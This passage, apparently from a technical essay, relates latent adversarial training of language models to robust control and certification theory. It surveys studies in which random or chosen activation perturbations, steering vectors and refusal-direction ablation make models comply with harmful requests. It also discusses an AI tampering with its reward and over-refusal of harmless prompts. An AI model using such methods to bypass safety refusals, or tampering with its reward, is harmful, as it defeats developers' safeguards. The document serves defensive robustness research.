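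Chen and colleagues' own attacker learns several directions at once. It adds each direction to an early layer and records the average change at a later layer as one column of a matrix. It maximises the sum of the matrix's singular values, which rewards changes that are large and different from one another. For two changes of length 1, the sum is about 1.41 if they are identical and 2 if they are at right angles. Chen and colleagues found that the resulting replies were more varied and that training on them made three models with seven to eight billion weights more robust to jailbreaks. However, because the attacker maximises the change in activations rather than the model's loss, and the model trains on the average over the directions, the method no longer solves a worst-case problem, though it may cover more failures than ordinary LAT.

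### What does not carry over from the linear case

In the linear problem, every point where both players' gradients vanish is an equilibrium, so a training run that converges has found the right answer. This is not guaranteed for a neural network. Standard software can also compute $\|T(K)\|_\infty$ in the linear problem, which shows whether a starting controller is safe. For a language model, nobody can compute the worst amplification over all perturbations within the budget.

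Other differences favour LAT. In LAT, $\epsilon$ limits the size of the perturbation rather than penalising it, so the loss does not reward the model when the attacker uses a larger one. The model therefore cannot exploit a frozen attacker as the controller did at $K=-6.6$. LAT also computes new perturbations for each batch, so the model has only a few updates in which to overfit to old ones. However, the game with loss $\theta\delta$ also limits the attacker, and it still cycles when each side optimises fully.

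The proof also requires a zero-sum game. The game in Sheshadri and colleagues' jailbreak experiments is nearly zero-sum, because the attacker makes the harmful reply more likely and the refusal less likely, while the model does the reverse. But the two losses do not add up to a constant, so the theorem would not cover this form of LAT even if the network were linear.

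## How much internal perturbation can a safety behavior withstand?

The amount of perturbation a safety behavior can withstand depends on the perturbation's direction as well as its size. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) added random vectors to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, each three-quarters as long as a typical activation. The model had refused all 100 harmful requests without the vectors, but complied 4.6% of the time with them. Its accuracy on the general-knowledge test MMLU fell by less than 1%. Perturbations succeed more often when an attacker chooses their direction. No one appears to have published the size of the smallest perturbation that makes refusal fail, which is the figure a control engineer would want.

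### Gain and phase margins

Control engineers commonly describe the robustness of a feedback loop with two numbers. The gain margin is the factor by which the controller's reaction can strengthen before the loop becomes unstable. The phase margin is the extra lag, expressed as an angle, that the loop can tolerate at the frequency where a signal returns from one trip around the loop at its original strength.

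Take the car whose engine responds after half a second, and suppose that its speed error $x$ follows

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=-k\,x(t-\tau),$$

where $\tau$ is the delay and $k$ is the strength of the controller's reaction. This loop is stable when $k\tau$ is below $\pi/2$, or about 1.57. With $k=2$ per second and $\tau=0.5$ seconds, $k\tau=1$, so the gain margin is 1.57. The phase margin is $\pi/2-1$ radians, about 33 degrees, which corresponds to an extra delay of 0.29 seconds. An engine with a full second's delay would make the loop unstable. Neither margin changes if the engineer measures speed in different units.

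Some loops also fail when the controller reacts too weakly. In Zhang, Hu and Başar's one-number system, for example, the undisturbed loop would stay stable if the equilibrium gain were multiplied by any factor between 0.69 and 1.49.

### A margin for refusal

The counterpart for a language model would be the smallest change to the activations, relative to their own size, that flips a behavior. For a prompt $x$, a layer $\ell$ and a direction $v$ of length 1, let

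$$m_\ell(x,v)=\min\left\{\frac{\alpha}{\|h_\ell(x)\|}:\ \alpha\ge0\ \text{and adding}\ \alpha v\ \text{flips the behavior}\right\},$$

where $h_\ell(x)$ is the activation before the change. The worst-case margin $m_\ell(x)$ is the smallest value over all directions. If it is 0.1, some perturbation a tenth as long as the activation is enough. Any successful attack gives an upper limit on this margin, but only a proof can give a lower one.

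This is an analogy with control, since a reply switches once from refusal to compliance, while an unstable loop produces errors that keep growing. Multiplying the part of the activation along a refusal direction $r$ by a factor $g$ would match the gain margin more closely. Setting $g=0$ removes that part completely, which researchers call ablation. The ablation experiments described below set $g$ directly to zero, so they don't show how far $g$ could fall before the model stopped refusing.

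The margin has to be measured on both harmful and harmless requests, because a model should refuse the first and answer the second. Suppose a model refuses whenever its activation extends more than 7 units along $r$, where a unit is 1% of the activation's length. If a harmful request is at 10 and a harmless one is at 4, each has a margin of 3%. Lowering the threshold to 5 raises the harmful request's margin to 5% but cuts the harmless one's to 1%. The two margins add up to 6% unless training moves the activations further apart. A model that refuses everything has an unlimited margin on harmful requests but none on harmless ones, and a developer who reports only attack success would miss the second problem.

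*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) reports how changing a model's activations affects its refusals of both jailbreaks and harmless prompts. The researchers took the average difference between a model's activations with and without their defence, then added it to the undefended model's activations. The model refused more jailbreaks as they increased the strength of this addition. It rarely refused harmless prompts at moderate strengths, but it refused about 21% of them at the highest strength.

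Steering a model toward compliance reduces its safety margin on harmful requests. *Steering Externalities* (2026) tested vectors meant to make models more compliant or to make them answer in JSON, a data format. Both kinds of vector lowered the refusal rate of every model tested, but the JSON vectors had a smaller effect. The compliance vectors moved the activations of harmful prompts toward those of harmless ones.

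A perturbation can also make the model incoherent without making it comply with harmful requests. Korznikov and colleagues count nonsense as a safe reply. In their test of one harmful request on Falcon3-7B, compliance peaked at 3% when the perturbation was 0.75 times the typical activation length, then fell as larger perturbations made the text incoherent. Testing only one large perturbation size could therefore miss a smaller one that causes harmful compliance.

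### Why absolute lengths mislead

Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, trained language models with a separate input channel that specifies what the coming text should be about. They compared their three-billion-weight model, Mancelle-3B, with three open models of similar size that they steered by ordinary methods such as prompts and added vectors. In one test they tried to undo the steering by subtracting a direction for the chosen concept from the residual stream, about three-quarters of the way through each network. The typical length of the residual stream at that point differed by a factor of more than 500. The last column of this table shows how large a perturbation of length 6, the budget in two of the LAT recipes above, would be in each model:

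| Model | Typical length | Length 6 as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Mancelle-3B | 7,459 | 0.08% |
| Pythia-2.8B, fine-tuned | 228 | 2.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 127 | 4.7% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 13 | 46% |

Castillo and colleagues set the length of each perturbation as a multiple, from zero to two, of the typical length of the model's own activations. A fixed length would have made Mancelle-3B look extremely robust simply because its activations are large. At twice the typical length, every method on every model lost most of the concept and nearly all of its fluency. They therefore measured how much of the concept the attack could remove while the text kept at least 80% of its original fluency score. By that measure, Mancelle-3B fell in the middle of the ordinary methods, although it had withstood attacks through text much better than most of them. These tests concern topics such as rental services,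 so they do not measure how much perturbation refusal can withstand.

In LAT, a model can weaken a fixed $\epsilon$ by learning to produce larger activations, and a relative scale also prevents this. But a ratio of lengths does not show whether text could produce the perturbed activations. In another test, Castillo and colleagues fed optimised vectors directly into 14 of Mancelle-3B's layers, which removed most of the steering. More than a third of the entries in the vectors they examined lay outside the range that any real token produces. When they allowed only mixtures of real tokens, the attack removed about a tenth of the steering.

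### Layers, directions and prompts

A model's margin can vary widely depending on which layer is perturbed. When Korznikov and colleagues tested random vectors on a single harmful request, Llama 3.1 8B complied most often when the vectors were added at layer 16 of 32, and much less often when they were added in the late layers. In *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) perturbed each layer in turn while models responded to 100 harmful requests. On the same Llama model, random noise succeeded on 41% of the requests at the most vulnerable layer, and on 96% when success at any layer counted. Part of that gap arises because testing more layers gave the attack more tries.

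Steering a model along a direction with a harmless-sounding meaning can make it comply with many more harmful requests. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), steering a 14-billion-weight Qwen model toward "self-awareness" raised the success rate of harmful requests from 4% to 42%. Combining the steering with simple prompt attacks raised it to 80%. A plausible explanation is that the prompt moves the activations part of the way toward compliance, so a smaller perturbation can move them the rest of the way. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025) support this explanation. They analysed seven jailbreak methods and found that the methods push activations from harmful requests across a boundary beyond which models become less sensitive to harm.

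Robustness also depends on the request. Under random perturbation, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 13% of requests about fraud and deception but only 0.1% of those for sexual content. Korznikov and colleagues also tried 1,000 directions from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into features people can often interpret. Of these, 817 made the model comply with at least one of the 100 harmful requests, but the most damaging direction worked on only 35. A developer who tests a harmful direction on only a few prompts could easily conclude that it is safe.

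For models that reason in text before answering, the margin also depends on whether the perturbation can change the reasoning. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) applied the same steering against refusal in three conditions. The model complied 39% of the time when its original reasoning stayed fixed, 70% when it gave no reasoning, and 94% when it wrote new reasoning while being steered. Gu and colleagues also found that the effects of noise build up as a model writes more words. A margin measured on the first word of a reply may therefore be too high.

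A failed attack may only mean that the perturbation was in a poor direction. Before testing other claims, *PRISM* (2026) checked whether its steering method could change refusal at all. Steering raised compliance with harmful requests by 30.6 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B but by only 3.4 in Qwen3-32B, so the paper drew no causal conclusion about the Qwen model. The small effect could mean that Qwen's refusal has a large margin against perturbation, or that the chosen direction has little effect on refusal in that model.

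### Random and worst-case perturbations

Geometry explains much of the difference between random noise and an attack. In a space of $d$ dimensions, a random vector of length 1 has a component of typical size $1/\sqrt d$ along any given direction. The residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 dimensions, so the typical component is $1/64$. If refusal depended on one direction, as in the threshold example, a random perturbation would typically need to be about 64 times as long as the most efficient one to have the same effect.

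This turns Korznikov and colleagues' result into a rough worst-case margin. A random direction has a component above 0.026 along the refusal direction about 4.6% of the time. With perturbations 0.75 times the length of the activation, a perturbation of $0.75\times0.026$, or about 2% of that length, along the refusal direction would then be enough to flip the reply. The estimate assumes that every request has the same margin and that one direction controls refusal, so it could easily be wrong by a large factor.

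Korznikov and colleagues doubt that a single direction explains their results, because the harmful autoencoder features they found had a cosine similarity near zero with a known refusal direction. But in this calculation, a similarity of only 0.026 is enough to flip the reply. Their measurement therefore counts against the one-direction account only if the similarities were smaller than that.

Gu and colleagues compared random and chosen directions at equal size. They adjusted each perturbation to have the same mean and spread as the activation it modified. This also gives it the same length, so its relative size is exactly 1, although they describe such changes as small. The chosen direction came from a single gradient calculation aimed at a harmful reply:

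| Model | Random noise, worst layer | Gradient direction, worst layer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 55% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruct | 45% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 69% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruct | 41% | 82% |

The gradient step doubled the success rate on the Llama chat model but did slightly worse than noise on its base version. One gradient step is a weak search, so the true worst-case success rate may be higher in every row. Stanislav Fort's 2023 paper on scaling laws for attacks on activations was an early study of perturbations that an attacker optimises.

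Gu and colleagues' 41% failure rate for the Llama chat model under random noise is far above the 4.6% that Korznikov and colleagues report. Gu and colleagues report the worst layer, while Korznikov and colleagues average across 1,000 directions at the middle layer. Gu and colleagues also use perturbations a third longer, different requests and a different grader. Given these differences, neither figure establishes the model's general failure rate under noise.

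For each model, Korznikov and colleagues also built a stronger vector by averaging 20 random ones that had each made the model comply with the same request. On the other 99 requests, this combined vector produced about four times as much compliance as random vectors, on average across models. The rate on Falcon3-7B rose from 5.7% to 63.4%, but the combined vector did not increase compliance on Qwen2.5-32B. Averaging probably cancels much of what differs between the 20 vectors and keeps what they share. Different harmful requests therefore seem to share some weakness, even though the individual vectors transfer poorly from one request to another.

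Random perturbations can also change a model's choices without reducing its factual accuracy. In experiments reported in *The Pain Axis* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model chose harmful options in 0–1.5% of trials without perturbation and in 8–19% when perturbed along random directions. A direction associated with fear gave 3–16%, no more than the random ones. The model still answered 138 of 200 factual questions correctly under a random direction, compared with 137 normally. Researchers therefore need to compare a steering vector with random vectors of the same length before attributing harmful choices to its meaning.

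Internal perturbations can also arise without an attacker. In *Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities in Aligned LLMs*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that approximating a model's activations to run it more efficiently can weaken its safety. In control theory terms, such an approximation resembles a modelling error more than a deliberate disturbance.

Gu and colleagues trained models to keep giving their original replies under random noise at the fragile layers. On held-out cases, the success rate of noise at the worst layer fell from 60% to 28% for Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, but only from 35% to 30% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. These tests used the same kind of noise as the training, so they provide little evidence about robustness in the worst direction. A model can learn to ignore typical noise and still be vulnerable to perturbations in a few directions that random sampling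 almost never finds.

### How LAT changes the representation of refusal

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* tests a perturbation that targets refusal itself. The study compares three versions of the Llama 2 7B chat model: the original, one with further adversarial training on perturbed embeddings, and one with LAT at layer 4. For each version, the researchers subtracted the average activation on 100 harmless instructions from the average on 100 harmful ones, at layer 14. They used the result as a refusal vector and removed that direction from the activations at every layer while the model answered 520 harmful requests. They also tried vectors taken from one model on another. The figures are the share of requests each model still refused:

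| Model | Its own vector | Original model's vector | LAT model's vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.38% | 20.38% | 10.77% |
| Embedding training | 38.08% | 24.04% | 13.65% |
| LAT | 16.92% | 25.77% | 16.92% |

The LAT model refused most often when all three models faced the same vector, whether that vector came from the original model or the LAT model. But it refused least often when each model faced its own vector. Refusal rates depend on the strength of the vector as well as the model's resistance, and the LAT model's vector was the most damaging to all three, so the LAT model faced the strongest attack in the second comparison. The model with embedding training faced the weakest, and its refusal rate fell from 38.08% with its own vector to 13.65% with the LAT model's.

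Some of the differences are small. The 95% confidence intervals for LAT and embedding training overlap heavily under the original model's vector, as do those for LAT and the original model when each is tested with its own vector. An attacker with access to the weights can compute a model's own vector, so the own-vector column is closer to a worst case than a test with another model's vector. LAT brought no benefit in that column. The study tested only harmful requests, so it does not show whether LAT changed the margin on harmless ones.

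To find out why the LAT vector was so effective, the researchers took the difference in activations for each pair of harmful and harmless instructions and looked for the directions that explained most of the variation. In the LAT model, the first direction explained about 54% and the second about 20%, compared with only about 5% for the second direction in the other two models, so LAT spread refusal over an extra direction. But the first two directions together explained about 74% in the LAT model, compared with 54% in the original and 49% after embedding training, so the representation was more concentrated overall. The researchers had expected LAT to disperse refusal, but they suggest that one vector can capture it more completely, so removing that vector weakens refusal more.

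Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, offers a measure of this concentration called stable rank. For a set of activation differences, it is 1 divided by the first direction's share of the total squared size. The reported shares give stable ranks of roughly 1.9 for the LAT model, 2.0 for the original and 2.3 for the embedding-training model. The models' refusal rates against their own vectors follow the same order, but three models are too few to establish a pattern.

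Labunets traces low stable rank to repetitive training data. If every refusal in the data opens with the same word, the training targets for the first word have a stable rank of 1. With four equally common opening words, the stable rank is 4. In experiments on a one-billion-weight OLMo 2 model, more varied openings were associated with higher stable ranks inside the network and made refusal harder to remove by ablation. LAT also trains on written refusals, so a developer could vary their opening words and check whether the model becomes more robust to its own vector. No published LAT experiment appears to have tested this.

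## Can robustness to internal perturbations be proved?

Researchers can prove that some small networks withstand every perturbation up to a useful size. Nobody appears to have proved the same for a language model that performs as well as an ordinary one. In the most direct attempt, researchers trained transformers under a guaranteed limit on their sensitivity. The transformers matched an ordinary small model only when the limit was raised to $10^{264}$, which is too high to rule out any realistic attack.

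### A failed search and a proof

For any set of perturbations,

$$\text{worst loss found}\;\le\;\text{true worst loss}\;\le\;\text{proven bound}.$$

An attacker's search, including the one in LAT, gives only the quantity on the left, but a certificate needs the quantity on the right. Adversarial training in general therefore has no guarantee, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*. They add that researchers have repeatedly proposed defences that stopped known attacks but failed against stronger or better-tuned ones.

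A model can be robust even if no one can prove it. Proof is easy for a linear classifier, because a formula gives the distance from an input to the point where the decision changes, but that distance may be tiny. A complete verifier would always either prove robustness or produce a counterexample, but complete verification is as intractable as finding the worst perturbation. Practical methods therefore compute a bound that may understate the model's robustness.

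### The small-gain theorem

Control engineers have the same problem when they don't know the error in their model, and the small-gain theorem is their basic tool. The gain of a stable linear system is the most it can amplify a signal at any frequency, written $\|\cdot\|_\infty$. If $T$ is the known part of a feedback loop and $\Delta$ is the unknown error, both stable, then the loop is stable whenever

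$$\|\Delta\|_\infty\,\|T\|_\infty<1.$$

Each trip around the loop multiplies a signal by at most this product. If the product is 0.8, the signal shrinks to at most 0.8, then 0.64, then 0.51 of its original size. The original signal and all its later passes add up to at most five times the original.

The test can be far too conservative for one particular error. The espresso machine's matrix had a gain of about 250. With a 10% error in both channels, the product of the gain and the error is about 25, so the theorem gives no guarantee, although the loop can withstand errors of that form up to 200%.

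The test is exact if the loop must withstand every error below a given size (Stoorvogel, Lotfifard and Saberi, 2025, *On MIMO Stability Analysis Methods Applied to Inverter-Based Resources*). The espresso machine's leak of 0.004 is just large enough to bring the product to 1, and it makes the loop unstable. A designer who must allow for all errors of that size therefore can't use a weaker condition. The paper criticises power-grid studies that apply the theorem to two systems whose equations are both known, since those engineers could check stability directly. The robust stability condition for the double-loop algorithm is the same kind of test.

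The theorem doesn't apply directly to LAT, because the perturbation is a fixed vector and a single forward pass has no loop to feed it back. However, the gain of a chain of systems is still at most the product of their individual gains, and Seidman and colleagues' layer-by-layer bound applies this rule to a network.

### From gains to Lipschitz constants

For a nonlinear function $g$, the counterpart of gain is the Lipschitz constant, the smallest $L$ for which

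$$\|g(h)-g(h')\|\le L\,\|h-h'\|$$

for every pair of inputs $h$ and $h'$. Suppose $g$ turns activations into a score for each possible next token, and the highest score leads the second highest by a margin $m$. The top token then can't change under any perturbation shorter than

$$r=\frac{m}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

The $\sqrt2$ appears because a perturbation can lower one score while raising the other. Once $L$ is known, the certificate requires very little computation, because one forward pass gives $m$.

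The difficulty is finding a small enough $L$. If the part that a residual layer adds has Lipschitz constant $K$, the whole layer has a constant of at most $1+K$, as *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) notes. Take 32 layers with $K=0.5$, so that each has a gain of at most 1.5. The bound for all of them is

$$1.5^{32}\approx 431{,}000,$$

and the provable radius shrinks by the same factor. Leaving aside the final step from activations to scores, a margin of 8 would give a radius of about 0.000013. Certifying a budget of $\epsilon=6$, which two of the LAT recipes use, would require $L$ to be below about 0.94, so the layers could not amplify perturbations at all. Perturbing the activations after layer 16 leaves only 16 layers to bound, but even then the product is 657.

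The true sensitivity can be far lower than the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants. Suppose the odd layers multiply one direction by 1.5 and another by 0.5, and the even layers do the reverse. Each pair of layers then multiplies both directions by 0.75, so after 32 layers every perturbation has shrunk to about a hundredth of its original size. The product bound is still 1.5^32, or about 431,000. A global Lipschitz constant must also cover activations that the model never produces.

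Attention makes the problem harder because it has no finite Lipschitz constant over all possible inputs. It weights tokens using products of activations, so its sensitivity grows with the size of the activations. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) notes that a constant does exist when inputs stay within a ball of fixed radius, as they do in practice. The perturbation budget in LAT keeps the perturbed activations bounded too. Even then, according to *Semantic Smoothing*, the constant for self-attention scales as $\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of tokens. A prompt four times as long could double the constant at each layer, raising the product of the constants over 32 layers by a factor of up to about four billion. In *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025) derived a tighter bound that holds near a given input and depends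 on how attention is spread over the tokens.

### Tighter bounds for small networks

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, improved on the product by borrowing a method from robust control. Common activation functions have a slope between 0 and 1. If the input to one changes by $a$ and the output by $b$, then

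$$b\,(a-b)\ge0,$$

so the output moves in the same direction as the input and no further. Their method, LipSDP, replaces each activation function with the set of all functions that satisfy this inequality, then bounds the amplification for the whole set. Robust control treats an unknown modelling error in the same way. The calculation is a semidefinite program, an optimisation over matrices that computers can solve reliably when the problem is small.

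The bounds came very close to the true Lipschitz constants of networks with five hidden layers that recognised handwritten digits. But computation time grows quickly with the number of neurons. A version with one variable per neuron took 5 seconds for a network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons and 735 seconds for one with 3,000. The feed-forward layers of Llama 2 7B contain about 350,000 neurons, and the method does not cover attention.

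*Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools* (Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer, 2024) reduces the computation by treating each layer as a time step and applying dynamic programming. It describes the nonlinear parts with integral quadratic constraints, which extend inequalities like the one above to whole signals. The method handles convolutional and residual layers, among others, but not attention. It was tested on networks for the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) still describes methods based on LipSDP as much less scalable than multiplying the layers' norms.

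### Transformers with an enforced limit

One can also limit a model's sensitivity throughout training instead of bounding it afterwards. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) did this for transformers in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*. After each training step, they limited how far each weight matrix could stretch a vector. They also removed layer normalisation, reduced the scale of the attention scores, and replaced the usual residual sum with a weighted average:

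$$\frac{N-1}{N}\,x+\frac1N\,\mathrm{block}(x),$$

where $N$ is the number of layers. In an ordinary residual layer, even a block with constant 1 can double the bound, while the average keeps it at 1. This works only if the activations stay small, and Newhouse and colleagues could not get high performance without relaxing that limit.

Their largest models had 145 million weights and learned to predict text from the internet. Accuracy is the share of next tokens predicted correctly:

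| Proven Lipschitz bound | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10 | 21.2% |
| $10^{105}$ | 34.8% |
| $10^{110}$ | 36.5% |
| $10^{134}$ | 36.2% |
| $10^{264}$ | 39.5% |
| None (ordinary model) | 39.4% |

The model with a bound of $10^{264}$ also used four times as much training text as the ordinary model. No model in the table combines a useful bound with competitive accuracy. Results were better on a smaller problem, where a three-layer transformer trained on Shakespeare reached 60% accuracy with a bound below 2. It also had a lower loss than a larger published baseline, though Newhouse and colleagues caution that the baseline may not have been carefully tuned.

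The bound of $10^{264}$ is probably far larger than the model's actual sensitivity. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the model's largest activation was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model, so it operates far from the worst case the bound allows for. This evidence is indirect, because a model with small activations could still be very sensitive to small changes in them. According to Brau and colleagues, nobody has certified a transformer at radii comparable to those certified for convolutional image networks.

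### Certificates from random noise

Randomized smoothing avoids Lipschitz constants by changing the system that needs the certificate. It runs a model many times with Gaussian noise added to its input and takes the majority answer. For a choice between two answers, if the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ in each entry and the more common answer has probability $p$, no perturbation shorter than

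$$r=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the majority. Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations below which a normal variable falls with probability $p$.

Developers could apply the same theorem to activations. Korznikov and colleagues' random vectors were three-quarters as long as a typical activation, so the noise in each of the 4,096 entries was about 1.2% of that length. Suppose Llama 3.1 8B refuses a particular request 95.4% of the time under such noise, its average across requests. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.954)$ is about 1.68, a majority of noisy runs would provably still refuse after the addition of any vector shorter than about 2% of the activation's length. This bound matches the earlier rough estimate of the refusal margin, but it doesn't assume that a single direction controls refusal.

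The proof covers the majority vote, not the original model. A developer would have to generate and grade many replies to every request. The guarantee would hold only at a chosen level of statistical confidence, and only for perturbations at the layer that receives the noise.

### A certificate for an added module

A proof can cover part of a system without covering the whole. In *Can a Dynamic Internal Field Govern a Transformer's Cognition?* (August 2026), Arrabal-Campos, Montoya and colleagues added a small dynamical module to transformers with about five million weights. The module monitors the model's computation and influences when it stops. The researchers proved the module stable by finding a single Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that falls at every step, for the whole range of settings in their trained models. Measured by this function, any deviation from the module's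 resting state shrinks by at least 4.8% per step if nothing else acts on the module.

But the module also receives a learned signal that depends on its own state. To prove this loop stable with a small-gain argument, they needed the signal's Lipschitz constant to be below 0.0192. The bounds they computed from the trained weights ranged from 0.367 to 0.918, up to about 48 times too high. The loop did not diverge in training, and they note that failing the test does not show instability, since small gain is only a sufficient condition here. They did not try to prove stability for the larger loop through the transformer because they had no Lipschitz bound on the transformer's response to the module.

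A developer using LAT with adapters would have the same problem. They could use an adapter's weights to bound its gain, but not to bound how much the frozen layers around it amplify a perturbation. In Arrabal-Campos and colleagues' experiments, the certified module's advantage was its proof, since an ordinary learned module without a certificate controlled computation about as well, and slightly better in one of two task families.

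### Does alignment require proof?

*The Hammer and the Nuke*, an essay on robustness and alignment, argues that some methods with proofs help with alignment in a way that empirical adversarial training does not. The "hammer" is a human who tricks an AI system, and the "nuke" is a very capable AI that tampers with its own reward. For example, a robot whose reward is a number in a computer's memory could learn to change the number instead of doing its job.

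Let $R$ be the intended reward, $\nu$ the amount that tampering adds, and $\pi$ the AI's policy, which is its rule for choosing actions. Leaving out discounting, the essay contrasts two problems:

$$\max_\pi\min_\nu\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t(R_t+\nu_t)\Big]
\qquad\text{and}\qquad
\max_\pi\max_\nu\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t(R_t+\nu_t)\Big].$$

In the first problem, an outside attacker chooses $\nu$ to hurt the AI, while in the second, the AI chooses $\nu$ to help itself, from among the changes its actions can bring about. A policy trained for the first problem can withstand harmful tampering and still exploit tampering that raises its reward. The essay therefore calls for policies whose actions provably don't depend on the state of the reward hardware. The relevant methods it names are randomized smoothing, Lipschitz-constrained networks, and interval bound propagation, which computes the range of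 outputs that a range of inputs can produce.

The distinction between the two problems is sound, but the conclusion about proof does not follow. A policy can ignore the reward hardware whether or not anyone has proved that it does. Ignoring the hardware is also not enough, because a robot that always tampers, whatever the memory contains, satisfies the essay's definition of invariance. Most of the named methods certify robustness only to small changes, and setting a reward to its maximum could be a very large change. The essay acknowledges that nobody knows how to specify which physical states make up the reward channel, and that its model leaves out an AI that rewrites its own policy.

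LAT's supporters can reply that the method aims to reduce unforeseen failures, not to prove that none remain. By that standard, the large drop in successful prefilling attacks on Llama 3 8B is progress, even if a better attack exists. Adversarial training can also make robustness easier to prove. Fazlyab and colleagues found that adversarially trained digit classifiers had lower proven Lipschitz bounds than normally trained ones, and they used the bounds to certify useful radii.

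Proof matters more when a single failure could do more harm. A lower average failure rate is valuable for a chatbot that occasionally gives a harmful answer. It is much less reassuring for a system that could do irreversible damage the first time it encounters a rare trigger, which was Christiano's original concern. Certificates can't currently rule out such a trigger in capable transformers because the available bounds are too loose.

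### What a certificate would leave out

Even a tight certificate would prove only that an output stays the same, not that it is correct. Brau and colleagues point out that a confidently wrong model would provably remain wrong throughout the certified region. If a model complies with a harmful request, the certificate would guarantee that it keeps complying under small perturbations.

A proof about the next token also covers very little of a reply. It might guarantee that the reply begins with "I", but "I can't help with that" and "I can help with that" both begin that way. To certify a whole reply, a developer would need a sufficient margin at every token, and the certified radius for the reply would be the smallest radius certified for any of its tokens. This works only if the model always picks the most likely token. With random sampling, a developer could at best bound how much the probabilities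 of different replies change.

The developer wants to prove something about meaning, such as "no reply gives usable instructions for making a weapon". This requires a mathematical test for such replies, which in practice would be another learned classifier. The proof would then cover only the classifier's score, so a harmful reply that the classifier missed would still pass. A bound on how closely a steering method keeps activations to a target would have the same limitation.

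Distance in activation space is not a reliable measure of difference in meaning. If a model is certified to refuse throughout a ball around a harmful request's activations, and the ball also contains a harmless request's activations, the certificate proves that the model wrongly refuses the harmless request.

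## What does robustness cost in ordinary performance?

Robustness usually reduces ordinary performance to some degree. For linear systems, theorems bound this loss. For language models, researchers have only measured it, and their results vary widely. Adversarial training that included latent adversarial training (LAT) lowered Llama 3 8B's MMLU score by 2.5 percentage points. A Qwen model trained with LAT kept its benchmark scores but refused 99% of a set of harmless prompts that look alarming.

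### The price in the one-step example

In the earlier one-step control example, with a starting error of $x=1$ and no disturbance, a correction $u$ has a cost of $(1+u)^2+u^2$. This cost is 0.50 for the ordinary controller, 0.56 for the robust controller with $\gamma^2=2$, and 0.85 for the one with $\gamma^2=1.1$. The robust controllers use extra effort to guard against a disturbance, and that effort is wasted when none arrives.

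| Correction $u$ | No disturbance | Worst disturbance up to 1/3 | Worst disturbance up to 5/6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-1/2$ | 0.50 | 0.94 | 2.03 |
| $-2/3$ | 0.56 | 0.89 | 1.81 |
| $-11/12$ | 0.85 | 1.01 | 1.68 |

Each controller does best under the conditions its designer assumed. Against a disturbance of up to 1/3, the most cautious controller does worse than the ordinary one. A designer who prepares for a much larger threat than the real one can therefore get worse performance both in ordinary conditions and under the real threat.

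For a budget $\epsilon$ of at most 1, robustness adds $\epsilon^2/2$ to the ordinary cost, so doubling the budget quadruples the increase. Moving $u$ from $-0.50$ to $-0.55$ raises the ordinary cost only from 0.500 to 0.505, but lowers the worst cost at a budget of 1/3 from 0.944 to 0.916. Further steps raise the ordinary cost more and lower the worst cost less, and beyond $u=-2/3$ both costs rise. The corrections between $-1/2$ and $-2/3$ form the Pareto frontier for this budget, where lowering one cost always raises the other.

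### Bounds for linear systems

Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control*, studied this price in systems that run indefinitely. Random noise $w_t$ and an adversary's push $\delta_t$ both act on the plant:

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+w_t+\delta_t.$$

The adversary's average power cannot exceed $\epsilon$. Removing the adversary gives the ordinary linear-quadratic problem, and removing the noise gives the H-infinity problem.

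Let $K_*$ be the best ordinary controller, $K_\gamma$ the robust controller at attenuation level $\gamma$, and $\mathrm{NC}(K)$ the average cost per step when only the random noise is present. For any controller $K$ that keeps the system stable,

$$\mathrm{NC}(K)-\mathrm{NC}(K_*)=\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma(K)\,(K-K_*)^\top(R+B^\top P_*B)(K-K_*)\big),$$

where $\Sigma(K)$ measures how widely the state varies and $P_*$ measures future cost under the ordinary controller. The gap depends on the square of the difference between the controllers, so small departures from $K_*$ cost little, as in the one-step example.

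To bound the gap from above, Lee and colleagues use the controllability gramian

$$W_\ell(A,B)=\sum_{t=0}^{\ell}A^tBB^\top(A^t)^\top.$$

Its smallest singular value, $\sigma_{\min}$, shows how well the controller can move the state in the direction that is hardest to reach. If $\gamma$ is large enough and the noise has variance $\sigma_w^2$ in every direction, then

$$\mathrm{NC}(K_\gamma)-\mathrm{NC}(K_*)\le\frac{C\,\sigma_w^2\,\gamma_\infty^8}{(\gamma^2-\gamma_\infty^2)^2}\left(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\min}(W_\ell(A,B))}}\right)^2.$$

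Here $\gamma_\infty$ is the smallest attenuation level that any controller can reach. $C$ collects the remaining factors, which depend mainly on the sizes of the system's matrices and stay bounded as $\gamma$ grows. Poor controllability makes $\sigma_{\min}$ small and the bound large.

Their lower bound has no hidden constant:

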